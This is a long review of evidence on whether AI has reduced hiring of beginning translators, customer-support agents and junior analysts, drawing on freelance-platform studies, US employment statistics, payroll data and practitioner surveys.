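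The method depends on two assumptions. The instrument must affect how much people use machine translation, which researchers can check in the data. It must also affect translators' jobs only through machine translation, which they can argue for but never fully prove. In the invented example, mobile internet might also help local companies find cheaper translators abroad, and local jobs would then disappear for a different reason. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's instrumental estimates and a series of placebo regressions supported their original finding.

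Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, reports an argument by Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation-software company wxrks, that counting searches for Google Translate does not reflect how the industry works. A manufacturer with a manual to translate will probably go to an agency, which will use professional software. Fairman has a commercial interest in the question, but his criticism is reasonable. If searches are only a rough guide to business use, the error would normally make the estimated effect too small. The result would be more doubtful if searches mainly reflected something else, such as the number of students or recent immigrants in an area, because these groups may themselves affect demand for translators.

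This study provides less evidence on pay. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news summary, reports that translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered as translators moved to work that the software could not do. Average pay can also recover because lower-paid translators leave. If three translators earn $20, $30 and $40 an hour and the lowest-paid one leaves, the average rises from $30 to $35 without anyone getting a raise.

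Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German skills across a range of occupations. An earlier OECD paper, *Not lost in translation*, tracked online adverts for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Lightcast, which supplied the data, concluded in a 2023 statement, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, that translation apps had not reduced the number of adverts. This is compatible with Llanos-Paredes and Frey's finding, because the total number of adverts can stay steady or rise even if it grows more slowly in places that use machine translation heavily. The OECD's data also end three years before ChatGPT was released.

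### The official count since its peak

But *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times analysis of US employment data, found that the number of interpreters and translators had fallen markedly in the previous five years. The occupation's share of US employment was almost 20% below its peak. Translators' pay had been falling relative to the national average since about 2010, and typical wages were now consistently below it for the first time.

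When total employment is growing, an occupation's share of employment falls by a larger percentage than its number of workers. If total employment had risen by 5% since the peak, a 20% lower share would mean about 16% fewer translators. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to ChatGPT alone, since five years before the analysis was 2021, when neural machine translation was already in wide use and the pandemic had disrupted the work of interpreters at conferences and in courts.

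The evidence for earlier years is less consistent. In the Financial Times data, growth became very slow around 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 49.4% growth between 2008 and 2018 fits this only if nearly all the growth came in the first two years, which seems unlikely. The bureau changed its methods after 2018, so its older figures cannot settle the question. Both sources could be right if most of the growth after 2010 was among freelancers, because the Financial Times data cover only employees.

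The official count leaves out freelancers, as do ADP's payroll records, the basis of the best-known estimates for young workers. This omission matters a great deal in translation. An agency that moves its staff translators onto freelance contracts reduces the official count even if it buys as much translation as before, and freelancers can lose most of their income without changing the count.

Official figures also count translators, who work with written text, together with interpreters, who work with speech. Suppose an occupation has 60 translators and 40 interpreters. If the number of translators falls by 30% and the number of interpreters grows by 10%, the total falls from 100 to 86, a decline of only 14%. If written translation is easier to automate than interpreting, the official count probably understates any loss of translation jobs.

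### Google's switch to neural networks

Freelance platforms such as Upwork fill part of this gap. Clients post jobs, freelancers bid for them, and the platform records each advert and payment. Contracts are short, so a change in demand shows up within weeks.

The best-designed study of these markets is *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal. In 2016, Google began moving Translate to neural networks, changing some language pairs before others. The researchers used this as a natural experiment, meaning that events outside their control created groups they could compare. If French–English changed in the autumn and Czech–English the following spring, for example, winter orders for Czech–English translation would indicate what would have happened to French–English orders without the new technology.

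The switch reduced the number of regular translations that clients bought by 13–20%, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). An earlier version of the study, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, found the drop both across the market and in individual translators' work. However, Google chose the order in which languages were switched, and may have started with those that had the most users and the most training text. Demand for human translation in those languages could have changed differently even without the switch.

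Yilmaz and colleagues found that the switch to neural machine translation had no detectable effect on transcreation, which means adapting a text such as an advertising slogan to work in another culture. Translators who lost routine orders in 2017 could still move into creative work, which fits the reported recovery in wages. ChatGPT reduced demand for both kinds of work, and by substantially more than the neural switch had.

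### Freelance work after ChatGPT

ChatGPT became available in nearly every language at once, so researchers could not compare languages with it and languages still without it. Instead, they have compared translation with other kinds of freelance work.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million job adverts posted on one large platform between January 2021 and September 2023. They used software to group the adverts into 116 clusters by the skills clients asked for, then sorted the clusters into three categories with help from the language model GPT-4o. They classed work as substitutable if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert, and as complementary if it still needed an expert but a model could at least halve the expert's time. They classed the rest as unaffected. Twelve clusters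 were substitutable, most of them kinds of writing or translation.

After ChatGPT's release, adverts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. Much of this gap came from a 17% rise in adverts for unaffected work. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 to estimate that substitutable work actually fell by 7%. Compounding the percentages is more accurate and gives a fall of about 11% (1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89).

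Demand for writing and translation skills fell by 20% to 50% relative to trend, with translation near the lower end of this range. Adverts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%. The decline was smaller for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handle less well, and adverts for Spanish localisation and translation did not fall significantly. The difference between languages is evidence that language models contributed to the decline, because a general slump in freelance work would probably not vary with how well the models handle each language. But the figures for individual skill clusters are less reliable than the overall result, since demand in some clusters may have been changing before ChatGPT.

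The three groups of clusters moved almost in parallel before the release, and a placebo test with a false release date in May 2022 found no effect. Clients' stated budgets did not change significantly. Each substitutable advert attracted more applicants, almost entirely because there were fewer adverts to apply for. These results suggest that the change came from clients wanting less work done, not from an influx of new freelancers.

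The table gives the changes in substitutable work by the length of the job and the experience the client wanted.

| Adverts for substitutable work | Change relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 weeks | −25% |
| 3 to 9 weeks | −13% (not significant) |
| 9 to 18 weeks | −11% (not significant) |
| 18 to 52 weeks | −6% (not significant) |
| Client would accept a novice | −17% |
| Client wants intermediate experience | −24% |
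| Client wants a veteran | −26% |

Short jobs account for about half of the adverts and most of the decline. Clients can paste a single letter or web page into a chatbot, but those who need a year of translation usually also need someone to manage terminology and take responsibility for mistakes. The estimated fall is smallest in adverts open to novices, even though freelancers without reviews presumably get started through short jobs. However, the three experience groups do not differ significantly.

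These experience figures are the closest the translation research comes to measuring entry-level demand, but they are rough. Clients choose the novice option when they are willing to hire an inexperienced freelancer cheaply, and only 12% of substitutable adverts use it. The option does not determine who applies or who gets the job. The figures also combine translation with writing, so they don't isolate demand for novice translators.

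Demand appears to have fallen further since 2023. New translation projects fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to data cited by the Financial Times from the Online Labour Index, an Oxford project that tracks freelance adverts. Teutloff and colleagues took their adverts from the same project, so the two figures are not independent. The 50% is also a simple before-and-after change, so it includes the effects of anything else that reduced freelance work in those years.

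In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) measured the jobs freelancers accepted and their earnings, rather than the jobs clients advertised. They paired each translator with a freelancer in construction design, a field where ChatGPT could do little to help, who had similar past jobs, prices and ratings, giving a sample of 2,276 people. From the six months before ChatGPT's release to the first ten months of 2023, translators' accepted jobs fell by about 9% and their earnings by about 30%, relative to their counterparts. Using the same method, they found that web developers' accepted jobs rose by 6%.

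The fall in jobs is the more reliable of the two translation figures. Translators in the wider sample had no new translation job on the platform in about four months out of five. Estimates of percentage changes in earnings depend heavily on how researchers treat months with no earnings, so the 30% figure does not show how much income the typical translator lost.

The comparison group is another problem. Photographers' jobs rose by about 24% relative to those of construction designers, which ChatGPT is unlikely to explain. Construction design work may therefore have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. If so, the comparison understates translators' losses.

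### Experienced freelancers lost more

Qiao and colleagues found that freelance translators with more past jobs than the median lost more work after ChatGPT's release than those with fewer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly replaced the routine work that beginners do. Qiao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may translate so well that experience no longer gives much advantage, or that experienced translators may have seen trouble coming and begun to leave.

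*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found a similar pattern in related work on Upwork. It compared freelancers in occupations that AI was likely to affect with freelancers in work such as data entry and video editing. The researchers' later summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that after ChatGPT's release, copyeditors, proofreaders and others doing text-heavy work won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers with the best client feedback and contract histories lost the most. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of stronger ones, so clients have less reason to pay extra for a good reputation.

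These results are evidence against the idea that AI hurts only beginners, but they don't show that beginners are safe, because the studies had little data on them. Qiao and colleagues removed anyone who had not accepted a job before November 2022, so a graduate who joined the platform in 2023 and never found a client is missing from their data. Hui and colleagues ranked freelancers by past performance, which a newcomer does not have. "Less experienced" here therefore means people with short records, who have already overcome the hardest part of getting started.

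One study found that adverts for substitutable work, which includes writing as well as translation, fell by 24%, while another found that jobs per established translator fell by 9%. These figures can't show whether newcomers lost more work than established translators, because the studies covered different kinds of work and used different comparison groups, and neither names the platform it studied.

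The contrast with payroll records may also reflect how the two markets work. A freelance client buys a finished translation and has no reason to care about the translator's career. When software makes an acceptable translation cheap, the premium for an excellent one falls. An employer hiring a graduate pays partly for the skills that person will develop over the next few years, and can save money immediately by not hiring. AI could therefore reduce experienced freelancers' earnings and the number of beginners employers hire.

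### Post-editing

Many agencies have kept their translators but changed the work. In post-editing, an agency runs a text through translation software and pays a freelancer to correct the result. Agencies expect this to take much less time than translating from scratch, so they pay less for it.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. At the new rate, a subtitler would have to finish more than three times as much video per hour to earn the same amount. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts described cuts of about 50% per word. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, said that thorough checking is harder than translating, because the translator has to study the original and the machine's version at the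 same time. A journalist interviewed these few translators for a book about technological change, so their accounts illustrate how rates can fall but don't establish the average cut.

Lower prices should bring in more customers. Hui and colleagues' Brookings summary cites a study which found that machine translation on eBay significantly increased cross-border trade, but trade that relies on software need not bring any work to human translators. If post-editing cut the price of a translation by 40%, customers would need to order about 67% more text to keep their total spending the same. Frey puts the US translation industry's revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10%. US consumer prices rose faster than that, so unless these figures already allow for inflation, the industry's revenue fell in real terms. Cheaper translation may well have led customers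 to order more of it, but the increase seems to have been too small to keep translators' employment growing at its old rate.

Post-editing may make it easier for beginners to get work. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse to do it, and people with less skill and experience are taking their place. This would fit the finding that experienced freelancers lost more. But beginners who get in this way start on lower rates and learn by correcting machine translations, which may be poor training for writing their own. This work may not last either, as more companies are starting to use machine translations without human correction.

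### What translators report

Surveys include freelancers and can cover things official statistics don't record, such as lost clients and trainee placements. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional translators' association to take a survey in November and December 2025. About 500, or 18%, started it, and 175 finished.

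Most respondents thought AI had affected their work at least somewhat. Many reported losing work, and many reported that clients insisted on AI tools. More agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted from translating to post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it, 52.8% were not, and the rest were undecided.

The survey also asked about supervising student placements. Three-quarters of those who answered said this did not apply to them. Of the 48 people to whom it did apply, 13 were no longer willing to supervise because of AI, 10 were less willing and 7 were more willing. Reluctance to take trainees would make it harder to enter the profession even if demand for translation were steady, but 48 answers are too few to do more than suggest that this is happening.

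People who choose to answer a survey like this are unlikely to be a random sample. Translators who have lost work to AI have a strong reason to spend 40 minutes on the questionnaire. But those who have already given up translation have probably left the association and never received the invitation. The answers do not suggest that only angry translators replied. When asked about AI in the profession, 44% of respondents had mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative.

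Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75% of translators expected generative AI to reduce their income. That figure measures expectations, so Bowker and Rodrigues' questions about work already lost are more useful for judging what has happened so far.

The Quebec survey included almost no beginners. Of the 186 people who described their background, only 4 had two years' experience or less, while 91 had more than twenty. Bowker and Rodrigues report similar experience levels in a 2025 British survey, where only about 20% of respondents had worked for less than ten years. They also cite the organisers of the annual European Language Industry Survey, who noted in 2025 and 2026 that the average age in the industry is high and that many people may soon leave.

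A shortage of young respondents could mean that young translators cannot find work, that they do not join associations or answer surveys, or that fewer people want the job. Bowker and Rodrigues note that enrolment in Canadian translation programmes is falling, so some of the missing beginners may have chosen another career without ever applying for translation work.

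## Are companies hiring fewer customer-support agents?

Most customer-support agents are employees, so payroll records and official counts cover them much better than freelance translators. Researchers have also compared the work of agents who have an AI assistant with that of agents who do not. These comparisons cannot show whether companies are hiring fewer agents, because an assistant can make every agent more productive while the employer recruits fewer of them.

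### What an AI assistant does for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study, followed about 5,000 agents who gave technical support to business customers by chat. Their company gradually introduced a GPT-based assistant, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and beginners and less skilled agents gained the most. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved changed little.

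Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in *Generative AI in Action*. In early 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen support agents on its shopping platform Taobao, while 3,045 others worked without it for four weeks. All had been in the job for less than a year. When a customer started a chat about a refund or a late delivery, for example, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

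Agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant did not change what Alibaba allowed agents to offer, so it could speed up a conversation without producing a better solution.

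These averages are small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, among agents who took up the assistant, using it in every chat would shorten chats by about 4% and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

The effect of having access to the assistant also varied widely between agents. The table shows it for agents grouped by the ratings customers gave them in the four weeks before the experiment.

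| Agents, by earlier customer rating | Time to identify the problem | Chat length | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | −1.6% (not significant) | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | No significant change | −0.28 |

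The best-rated agents gave worse service with the assistant. The share of their customers who were dissatisfied rose by 7 percentage points, and slightly more customers came back within three days. Agents in the bottom three fifths replied faster with the assistant, but the top fifth replied about 9% more slowly. Ni and colleagues think this happened because agents handle several chats at once. After a quick start with one customer, the top agents spent longer in other chats before returning, and more customers got in touch again within ten minutes. The evidence on switching between chats is only weakly significant.

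The contrast between the best and worst agents may be exaggerated. Some of the lowest-rated agents probably just had a bad month and would have improved without help, and some of the highest-rated would have declined. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each fifth should remove this effect. But in the lowest fifth, the ratings of agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, almost exactly the tool's estimated effect, which implies that similar agents without it did not improve at all. That would be surprising, so the estimates may include some natural rebound.

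Interviews suggest why an assistant may save little time. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company's call centre, where AI transcribes calls and fills in forms. The agents liked having less to type and memorise, but they had to shorten the software's wordy summaries and re-enter phone numbers that it had broken into pieces. One thought that typing a summary from scratch might have been quicker than editing the AI's.

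### Why helping beginners can mean hiring fewer of them

If the number of customer contacts stays the same and each agent resolves 15% more of them, an employer needs about 13% fewer agents. At the support desk in the earlier example, where 30 of 100 agents leave each year, this would cut a year's hiring from 30 people to 17.

Part of the saving comes from beginners learning faster. Suppose new agents work at half speed until they know the job. If that takes six months, a desk that hires 30 new agents a year loses as much output as 7.5 full-time workers would produce. If it takes two months, the loss falls to 2.5 workers, and the desk can manage with five fewer people. The employer then needs fewer beginners, even though each one is worth more to it.

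The Alibaba results imply a much smaller saving. Agents there handled an average of 2.7 chats at once, so shortening a chat by 1% does not free 1% of an agent's working time. The time they spent typing also did not change detectably. This assistant alone would give a manager little reason to hire fewer agents.

Software that answers customers before they reach an agent is probably a bigger threat to beginners than AI that helps agents. Taobao's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it cannot solve their problem. The experiment measured how much AI helped with the remaining chats. A better chatbot would pass on fewer chats and would probably take over the simple ones first, which beginners usually learn on.

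Both studies followed people who already had jobs. Only employment records can show whether employers have hired fewer beginners, or more because AI assistants make beginners better value.

### The official US count

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,595,750 customer service representatives, the government's term for support agents, in May 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). This is the latest count available. According to the Daily Herald, it was 130,180 lower than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%.

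The table compares this with older counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, and from its May 2020 and May 2023 estimates. The 2024 figure is the 2025 count plus the reported fall.

| Date | Customer service representatives | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1,854,750 | |
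| May 2007 | 2,193,430 | about +70,000 |
| May 2020 | 2,833,250 | +49,000 |
| May 2023 | 2,858,710 | +8,000 |
| May 2024 | 2,725,930 | −133,000 |
| May 2025 | 2,595,750 | −130,000 |

The number of US customer-support agents rose by 54% between 2002 and 2023, even though self-service websites, automated phone menus and offshoring (moving work to cheaper countries) were all common long before ChatGPT. These older changes may well have slowed the growth, which had almost stopped by the early 2020s. The number then fell by about 9% in two years, a clear break from the earlier trend.

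It is harder to say when the break began. The bureau explains in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* that each estimate pools six rounds of an employer survey spread over three years, which makes the estimates more precise but less useful for comparisons over time. The May 2025 estimate uses the rounds from November 2022 to May 2025, four of which were also used in the May 2024 estimate. The fall between the two estimates therefore comes mainly from replacing the rounds of November 2021 and May 2022 with those of November 2024 and May 2025.

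The new rounds make up a third of the sample, so to lower the total by 4.8% they would have to include about 14% fewer representatives than the rounds they replaced. That suggests a fall of around 5% a year over three years, part of which could have happened before ChatGPT's release. This rough calculation ignores the bureau's adjustments for changes in the size of each industry. The previous year's fall depends in the same way on rounds from November 2020 and May 2021, when the pandemic had moved a lot of shopping and banking online or onto the phone, so some of that fall may be the end of a temporary surge.

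The bureau also changed its methods in May 2021 and May 2022, which makes the older and newer estimates less comparable. It assumes that the mix of occupations within each industry changes slowly. If AI is changing that mix quickly, the published count will lag, and the true fall could be larger than 4.8%.

In its August 2026 outlook, *Customer Service Representatives*, the bureau projects that the occupation will lose 141,800 jobs, or 5%, from 2025 to 2035. The occupation lost almost that many in the year to May 2025 alone. The bureau attributes the expected decline to automation in general, including self-service systems and mobile apps, and expects retail to be the most affected.

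The bureau also expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. If about that many people left in the year to May 2025, a fall of 130,000 in the number of agents would mean that employers hired only about 160,000 replacements, 45% fewer than needed to keep the number steady. That fall would not have required any layoffs.

But the official count covers much more than call centres. Retailers employ 15% of customer service representatives, some of whom work at service desks in shops, and insurers employ another 12%. Only 8% work in business support services, the industry that includes outsourced call centres. A chatbot on a shop's website could reduce visits to its service desk, but so could an easier way to return parcels.

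### Young agents in payroll records

The official count does not include workers' ages, so evidence on young agents comes mainly from the study of ADP clients' payrolls. CBS News' *New study sheds light on what kinds of workers are losing jobs* covered the first version, from 2025. It reported that entry-level employment in software engineering and customer service fell by roughly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older workers in the same jobs grew. The fall in customer service alone may have been smaller, because CBS gave a single figure for the two occupations and technology companies also had a slump after the pandemic hiring boom.

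In the ADP sample, customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation among the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI. They therefore strongly affect that group's results, including the decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds.

Unlike most other exposed occupations, customer service typically requires only a high-school diploma and two to four weeks of training, with no previous experience. A weak market for university graduates therefore cannot explain much of the decline, although some agents have degrees. Many agents start before they turn 22, so the 22-to-25 age band misses some beginners. Because almost anyone can start in this occupation, a fall in the total number of agents also means fewer entry-level jobs, whatever the age of the people who would have filled them.

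There is some evidence that AI is now doing customer-support work rather than assisting with it. In Claude usage data from September 2025 to April 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer service representatives among their examples of occupations in the highest category for automation, but not among their examples for March 2025. The earlier data covered only people chatting with Claude directly, while the later data also include companies that connect Claude to their own software. The change could therefore reflect better coverage of company chatbots as well as more use of them.

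### What companies have announced

Most support departments had not cut staff because of AI by late 2026. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that only 21% of the 275 customer-service leaders surveyed by the advisory firm Gartner had done so. Those organisations cut 16.7% of their agents on average, which would be about 3.5% of agents across the whole group if all the organisations were the same size.

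That is too small to support claims that AI is emptying call centres, but it isn't negligible. The survey relies on managers' opinions about why they needed fewer people, and managers may not count an unfilled vacancy as a cut.

Three well-known companies show how much such announcements can change. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That figure is an estimate of labour saved, not a count of dismissals. Klarna bought much of its support from outsourcing firms, so most of any job losses would not appear on its own payroll. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again but kept the assistant.

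*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) uses Klarna as its example of a rollback, in which the automation works technically but the company reverses it because customers get worse service. Rollbacks are a reason to be careful with counts based on announcements, since the announcement usually gets more attention than the reversal.

In 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that AI had allowed it to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company then explained that it no longer needed to fill support posts when people left and that it had moved hundreds of employees to other departments. A reduction like this would involve few visible layoffs but would leave far fewer openings for beginners seeking support jobs at Salesforce. Salesforce also sells the AI product it credited with the savings, so it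 had a commercial reason to make them sound large.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to deal with them. In August, the bank apologised, withdrew the cuts and accepted that the jobs were not redundant.

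Companies have continued to expand automated support since then. Moneycontrol's *कॉल सेंटर वर्कर्स की जगह ले रहा AI* (2026), a Hindi summary of a Bloomberg report, names Microsoft and Uber among the companies betting on it and warns that India and the Philippines could suffer most.

### Has the work moved to India and the Philippines?

American and European companies have used call centres in India and the Philippines for decades because wages there are lower. US statistics don't include the agents there, so when the US count falls, software may have taken over the work or employers may have moved it abroad.

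Some reports from 2026 suggest that offshore centres were gaining work. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing sector was still growing in August, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that customer-support jobs would disappear. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports rapid growth in overseas call-centre employment. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues in the same article that AI is helping the industry to expand.

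Revelio Labs, which estimates employment largely from online professional profiles, reached a different conclusion for the world as a whole. Its *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has now fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after not doing so in any earlier quarter since 2009.

The worldwide total is more useful for deciding whether work moved or disappeared. If every job lost in the United States had gone to Manila or Bangalore, the total would have stayed the same. A fall implies that some of the work has disappeared, even if the Philippines has gained jobs. The cause could be chatbots, older kinds of self-service or companies spending less on support.

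However, Revelio's data may make the latest quarters look worse than they were. Many call-centre workers never create an online profile, and new hires may take months to add their job. Revelio also describes the decline as the loss of a route into office work in lower-income countries, which is hard to reconcile with Slok's account of growth in the same places. Payroll records from Indian and Philippine employers would be better evidence than either source.

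AI could also encourage companies to move work abroad. If an assistant helps new agents write fluent English and find the right answer quickly, American customers will notice less difference between an agent in Manila and one in Texas. *Generative AI at Work* found that the assistant improved the English of agents working outside the United States. If companies moved jobs abroad as a result, AI would reduce entry-level hiring in America and increase it in countries like the Philippines, but a study limited to US data would show only the reduction.

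Labour costs give some idea of which jobs are most at risk. Ravindran and colleagues collected industry price guides for India. An Indian agent costs about 8 to 20 rupees a minute, including all overheads, while a supplier-managed voice AI service costs 4 to 9. Ravindran and colleagues describe the human as four to five times as expensive, but their own ranges suggest about twice. Some of the guides come from companies that sell voice AI, so even this gap may be overstated.

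An American agent on the median wage of $21.53 an hour costs about 30 rupees a minute in wages, at the exchange rate Ravindran and colleagues use. If voice AI cost about the same in both countries, replacing an American agent would save far more than replacing an Indian one. This could explain why agents in richer countries lose work first, to software and offshore centres at the same time. But the software may not stay cheap. Ravindran and colleagues cite a Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem, which is more than many offshore agents cost.

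Calls about one-time passwords, order status and payment reminders are the easiest to automate, and voice AI is handling more of them in India. People still handle most calls in which a customer raises several problems or switches between languages. This is likely to hurt beginners more than experienced agents, because the remaining calls are the difficult ones.

Evidence on the hiring of Indian graduates is much weaker. Ravindran and colleagues cite an Economic Times report that India's top IT companies combined added only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, which they interpret as a sharp fall in demand for entry-level workers. But these companies mostly do software work and run relatively few call centres. The figure is also a net change in headcount, so it does not show how many people they hired.

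## Are junior analysts being hired less often?

The number of analysts in the United States rose while the number of customer-support agents fell. The rise suggests that AI is not replacing the people who clean data and write first drafts, but the official counts include analysts of every age. There is much less evidence on junior analysts than on beginning translators or support agents. Freelance platforms record each job a translator accepts, and payroll studies give separate figures for support agents in their early twenties, but most of what is known about junior analysts comes from figures for larger groups that include them.

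### Who counts as a junior analyst?

This section covers four kinds of analyst. Financial analysts study companies' accounts and recommend investments. Management analysts, better known as consultants, advise organisations on how to run themselves. Market research analysts work out what customers want and what they will pay. Data analysts turn an organisation's records into charts and reports.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the first three, although it combines market research analysts with marketing specialists. It has no separate code for data analysts, so an employer might report them as data scientists, operations research analysts or market research analysts, depending on their duties.

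Occupation codes describe the work, not the worker's rank, so a graduate in the first month at a bank and a colleague who has rated shares for twenty years are both "financial and investment analysts". Job titles don't reliably separate junior from senior analysts either, because firms use them differently. At an investment bank, "analyst" is the lowest graduate rank, which people leave after two or three years, while at a stockbroker the analyst is often the senior person whose name goes on the report.

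Analysts are clearly among the workers whose tasks AI can do. According to Cottrill Research's *New Measures for Examining AI’s Impact on Labor Markets*, financial analysts and market research analysts are among the ten most exposed occupations on Anthropic's measure. Financial analysts rank slightly lower on the older *GPTs are GPTs* score, in the second most exposed fifth of the ADP payroll sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own ranking, which combines five such measures, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The bureau notes that the theoretical scores assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, so they probably understate how much of an analyst's work current models can do.

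### Analyst numbers are still growing

The table compares Bureau of Labor Statistics counts for May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, with those for May 2025. It includes accountants because they also do routine work with figures.

| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management analysts | 808,860 | 898,280 | +11% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 798,620 | 899,580 | +13% |
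| Accountants and auditors | 1,402,420 | 1,449,500 | +3% |

The two analyst groups grew by about 4% a year. For comparison, Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that total US employment rose by 0.8% between May 2024 and May 2025, while employment in 18 occupations the bureau had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2%.

Some of the growth in analyst employment may have happened before ChatGPT's release. Each estimate pools three years of survey rounds, so the table compares late 2019 to mid-2022 with late 2022 to mid-2025. Hiring during the boom of 2021 and 2022 would have raised the later figure more than the earlier one, even if firms had stopped adding analysts after the release.

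Employment of financial analysts is harder to track. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate rose 12%, from 291,370 in May 2022 to 325,220 a year later. The two estimates share four of their six survey rounds, so real growth is unlikely to explain the whole jump. Part of it may come from changes in how employers or the bureau classified jobs. A separate series, which the bureau uses for its projections, is steadier. In that series, the number of financial and investment analysts rose 2.4%, from 368,500 in 2024 (the figure in O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*) to 377,200 in 2025.

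The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Analysts*, updated in August 2026, projects that employment of financial analysts will grow 7% from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects growth from 2024 to 2034 of 33.5% for data scientists and 21.5% for operations research analysts, occupations that probably include many data analysts.

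These projections do not separate entry-level jobs from other jobs. The bureau expects about 29,500 openings a year for financial analysts, but only about 3,200 come from growth. The other nine-tenths arise when analysts retire or change occupation, and employers can fill those jobs with experienced people or, increasingly, consider whether to fill them.

Nor do the counts rule out a sharp fall among juniors, because growth among experienced analysts could more than make up for it.

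### Which payroll findings apply to analysts?

Payroll records could settle whether junior analysts are being hired less often, since they include ages and job titles. The ADP payroll data cover more than 730 occupations, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, publishes separate series for only four: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. It includes young analysts only in the totals for their AI exposure group.

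According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 shrank by 3.8% a year between November 2022 and April 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of the evidence, cautions against treating these payroll results as a forecast for investment banking or accounting. A bank whose juniors work faster could hire fewer of them, or it could keep the same team and ask for more analysis.

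The finding most likely to apply to analysts is that the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Financial analysts typically need a bachelor's degree but no previous experience, so most start at about 22. A cut in graduate recruitment would therefore quickly reduce the number aged 22 to 25.

The ADP sample and the government's household survey nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, which is also some reason to think the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is real in the industries that employ analysts. But these industries include software companies, and young developers' employment has fallen a lot, so analysts may account for little of the decline.

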